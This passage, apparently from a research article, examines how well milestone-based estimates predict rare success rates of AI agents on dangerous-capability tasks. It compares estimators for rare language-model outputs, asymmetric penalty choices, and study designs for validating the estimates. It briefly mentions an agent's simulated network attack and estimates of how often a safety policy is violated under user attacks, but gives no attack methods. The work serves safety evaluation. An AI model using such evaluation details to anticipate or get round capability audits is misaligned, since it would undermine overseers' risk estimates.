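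The assumption also does most of the work in the calculation. If the four stages can succeed together in any pattern, forty failures spread across them are no stronger as evidence than forty failed full trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues connect this point to earlier research on testing the components of safety-critical software. The upper limit on the success rate of one full trial is then about 9%. With the transport assumption and full reset, the same data give about one in 16,600, so the assumption accounts for a factor of roughly 1,500. (DeepMind's one in 2,700 is a Bayesian bound, so the two are not directly comparable.)

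More runs from the same prepared states would tighten the bound but wouldn't test the assumption. An evaluator could collect 10,000 failures at the third milestone and still not know how the agent would do from a state it had reached itself. To find out, the evaluator needs runs in which the agent passes the first two milestones itself, and a record with no successes contains no such runs.

Prepared states made later stages easier for GPT-3.5 and for several models on the linked maths questions, which is what an upper bound requires. But Højmark and colleagues found biases in both directions, so evaluators can't assume that prepared states always give cautious estimates.

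### Checks on rare language-model outputs

Researchers have validated other estimators at much lower rates by studying events that take little compute to sample. Parulekar and Liu compared four estimators on tokens as rare as one in a billion, using reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs (2³²) for each of eight types of text. Their models had one, two or four layers and were a tiny fraction of the size of modern ones.

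The results are evidence against assuming that relative error stays constant. One established method overestimated the probabilities, and its bias was much larger for the rarest tokens. Testing it only on more common tokens would have underestimated its error on the rarest ones.

Repeated runs did not reveal such errors. For 264 targets, Parulekar and Liu ran their own estimator and the established one five times each. The five estimates for a target were usually close together, but the typical error varied between targets by factors ranging from about 4 to more than 1,000. Differences between repeated runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. Similarly, getting the same result from repeated milestone estimates shows that the sampling noise is small but does not show that the estimate is right.

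One experiment is an especially clear case of failed transfer. Parulekar and Liu's estimator fits a simple probability distribution to a model's internal activations, and they varied how much weight the distribution gave to extreme values. On one type of text, the estimates for 92% of the tokens were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, which gives extreme values little weight, but none were with a distribution that allowed many more of them. The choice made little difference on the two other types of text, so an evaluator who had checked only those would have had no reason to reject the normal distribution. Each type of text had only 12 target tokens, but a difference between 92% and zero is too large to be noise.

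Even the reference probabilities were uncertain at the lowest rates. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the reference has a relative standard error of 48%. At one in ten million, the error is about 5%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the noisiest targets, their estimator no longer consistently beat the established one under a penalty that treated overestimates and underestimates equally.

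Their penalty has an adjustable parameter, α, that sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

Here ε is the small constant that keeps the penalty finite. A separate weight makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare events, and an optional setting gives the rarest events more weight. The table shows how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an equally large overestimate, ignoring ε.

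| α | Error by a factor of 10 | Error by a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 168 |

Setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu also use α = 4, at which an estimate ten times too low has about 1,750 times the loss of one ten times too high.

Changing α reversed the ranking of the two estimators on the one-layer model. At α = 1.5, the new estimator had an average penalty of 17 and the established one 67. At α = 2, a few severe underestimates raised the new estimator's average penalty to 670, while the established one's was 8. Evaluators who compare methods for agent tasks would also have to choose α, and they should do so before they see the results. Milestone estimates that miss some routes to success tend to be too low, so a penalty suited to dangerous capabilities would count heavily against them.

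*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gets more precise references by a different method. To measure how often a model writes a certain word fragment, it takes each ordinary run and adds up the probabilities the model gave the fragment at every step before it first appeared. Every run then contributes some information, even about an event with a probability of one in a billion. For the rarest such events, the references had relative standard errors of about 1%. Counting occurrences would take around 100 billion runs to reach even 10%.

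The paper covers more than 300 events on two models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters. For events on the smaller model with probabilities below one in ten million, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the reference, averaged across events. Each estimate used only 128 samples after training. This is a good result for such rare events, and it shows that researchers can measure accuracy at such low rates. But the error is much larger than the match on easy agent tasks would suggest.

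A few of the events required several tokens in a set order, so they most closely resemble a task with milestones. The paper warns that the usual diagnostics can show no problem even when the estimator misses a whole group of outputs that count as the event. A milestone estimate has the same weakness when the agent can finish by a route that no milestone covers.

A product of conditional probabilities has also passed a direct check outside agent tasks. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often an image classifier misreads slightly altered handwritten digits. It sets the intermediate stages from the data so that about one sample in ten passes each stage. Its average error, measured against heavy sampling, was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a traditional version with a hand-designed measure of progress. Both versions multiply stage rates, so the gap in error came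 from how the stages were defined.

The version that worked best on the digits did worse on language-model data. Wang and colleagues therefore measured progress differently there, and estimated how often a safety policy would be violated if a given share of users were trying to break it. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates may be further than 2.6% from the true probabilities. For a second type of attack, the team first refitted a correction factor using labelled examples. Evaluators can't do this for a task that an agent has never completed, because they have no successes to label.

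None of these tests closely resembles an agent task. They cover a single output token, a short piece of text, or a score on a fixed input, and the program can usually calculate the probabilities it needs or draw new samples with little compute. An agent may take hundreds of actions, change files and outside services, and recover from its mistakes. Parulekar and Liu say that their benchmark does not capture failures that develop over several steps. The tests show that errors can grow as outcomes become rarer, even in much simpler settings, but not how large those errors would be for an agent.

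### Ways to test agent estimates at lower rates

The most direct approach is to copy the design of the rare-output studies and do a very large number of full runs on agent tasks that use few tokens. The table gives the number of runs needed for a relative standard error of 20%, and their cost at 2,000 tokens per run.

| True success rate | Full runs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,475 | 5 million |
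| 0.1% | 24,975 | 50 million |
| 0.01% | 249,975 | 500 million |
| 0.0001% | 25 million | 50 billion |

A single run of AISI's simulated network attack could use 100 million tokens. With the tokens for five such runs, an evaluator could measure a success rate of one in 10,000 on a short task, then compare it with a milestone estimate. This would test whether relative error grows as success gets rarer, but it would leave out whatever makes long tasks different, such as errors that build up in the agent's history or changes to outside systems that the agent can't undo.

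An evaluator could study low success rates on more realistic tasks by using weaker models. They would choose a task that a strong model completes half the time, then give it to weaker and weaker models until the success rate fell to about 0.1%. The task and the possible ways to complete it would stay the same, so any change in the accuracy of the estimates would come from the models. Højmark's team used two models of different strength, but on different tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

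This design assumes that a weak model fails on an easy task in much the same way as a strong model fails on a hard one, which may be wrong. The weak model might make careless errors at every stage, while the strong one gets through most stages easily but lacks one difficult idea. How the agent is weakened also matters. For example, cutting its token budget could make success impossible rather than rare.

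An evaluator could instead keep the agent fixed and build a series of increasingly hard tasks. A scavenger hunt might have 5, 10 or 20 files, or the same number of files with harder puzzles. Adding files would mainly test whether errors compound across stages. Making the puzzles harder while leaving a known shortcut in place would test how much a missed route distorts the estimate. If the ratio of predicted to observed success changed steadily as the tasks got harder, the evaluator would have reason to distrust the prediction for the next task in the series, and might even be able to roughly correct it.

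Measuring success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% to the same relative precision would take about 278,000 full runs, with 90% of them on the hardest task. Estimates for harder tasks would still be extrapolations. The results would also provide little evidence about tasks with a new kind of obstacle, such as a defender who notices the attack. Tasks that are easy to grade by difficulty are also likely to divide cleanly into stages, which favours the milestone method.

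Recording predictions in advance is the best way to include the tasks that evaluators care about. Before a stronger model arrives, evaluators would publish their milestones, grading rules, stage results and estimates for tasks that no current model completes, which would stop them from choosing milestones to fit the later result. Parulekar and Liu took a similar precaution in their research on rare outputs, developing their method on four types of text and fixing it before testing it on four others. The guarantees in Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' analysis also hold only if evaluators choose the number of runs at each milestone before they see any results.

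Later completions could then test the predicted order of the tasks, but not the old model's success rates. To test the rates, evaluators would first measure the new model's stage rates, publish the product of those rates, and only then do the full runs. On a task that the new model completes in 5% of runs, 475 full runs would measure the rate with a relative standard error of 20%. At 100 million tokens per run, that would take 47.5 billion tokens. On tasks as long as AISI's network attack, even this test would therefore be limited to success rates well above those that milestones are meant to estimate.
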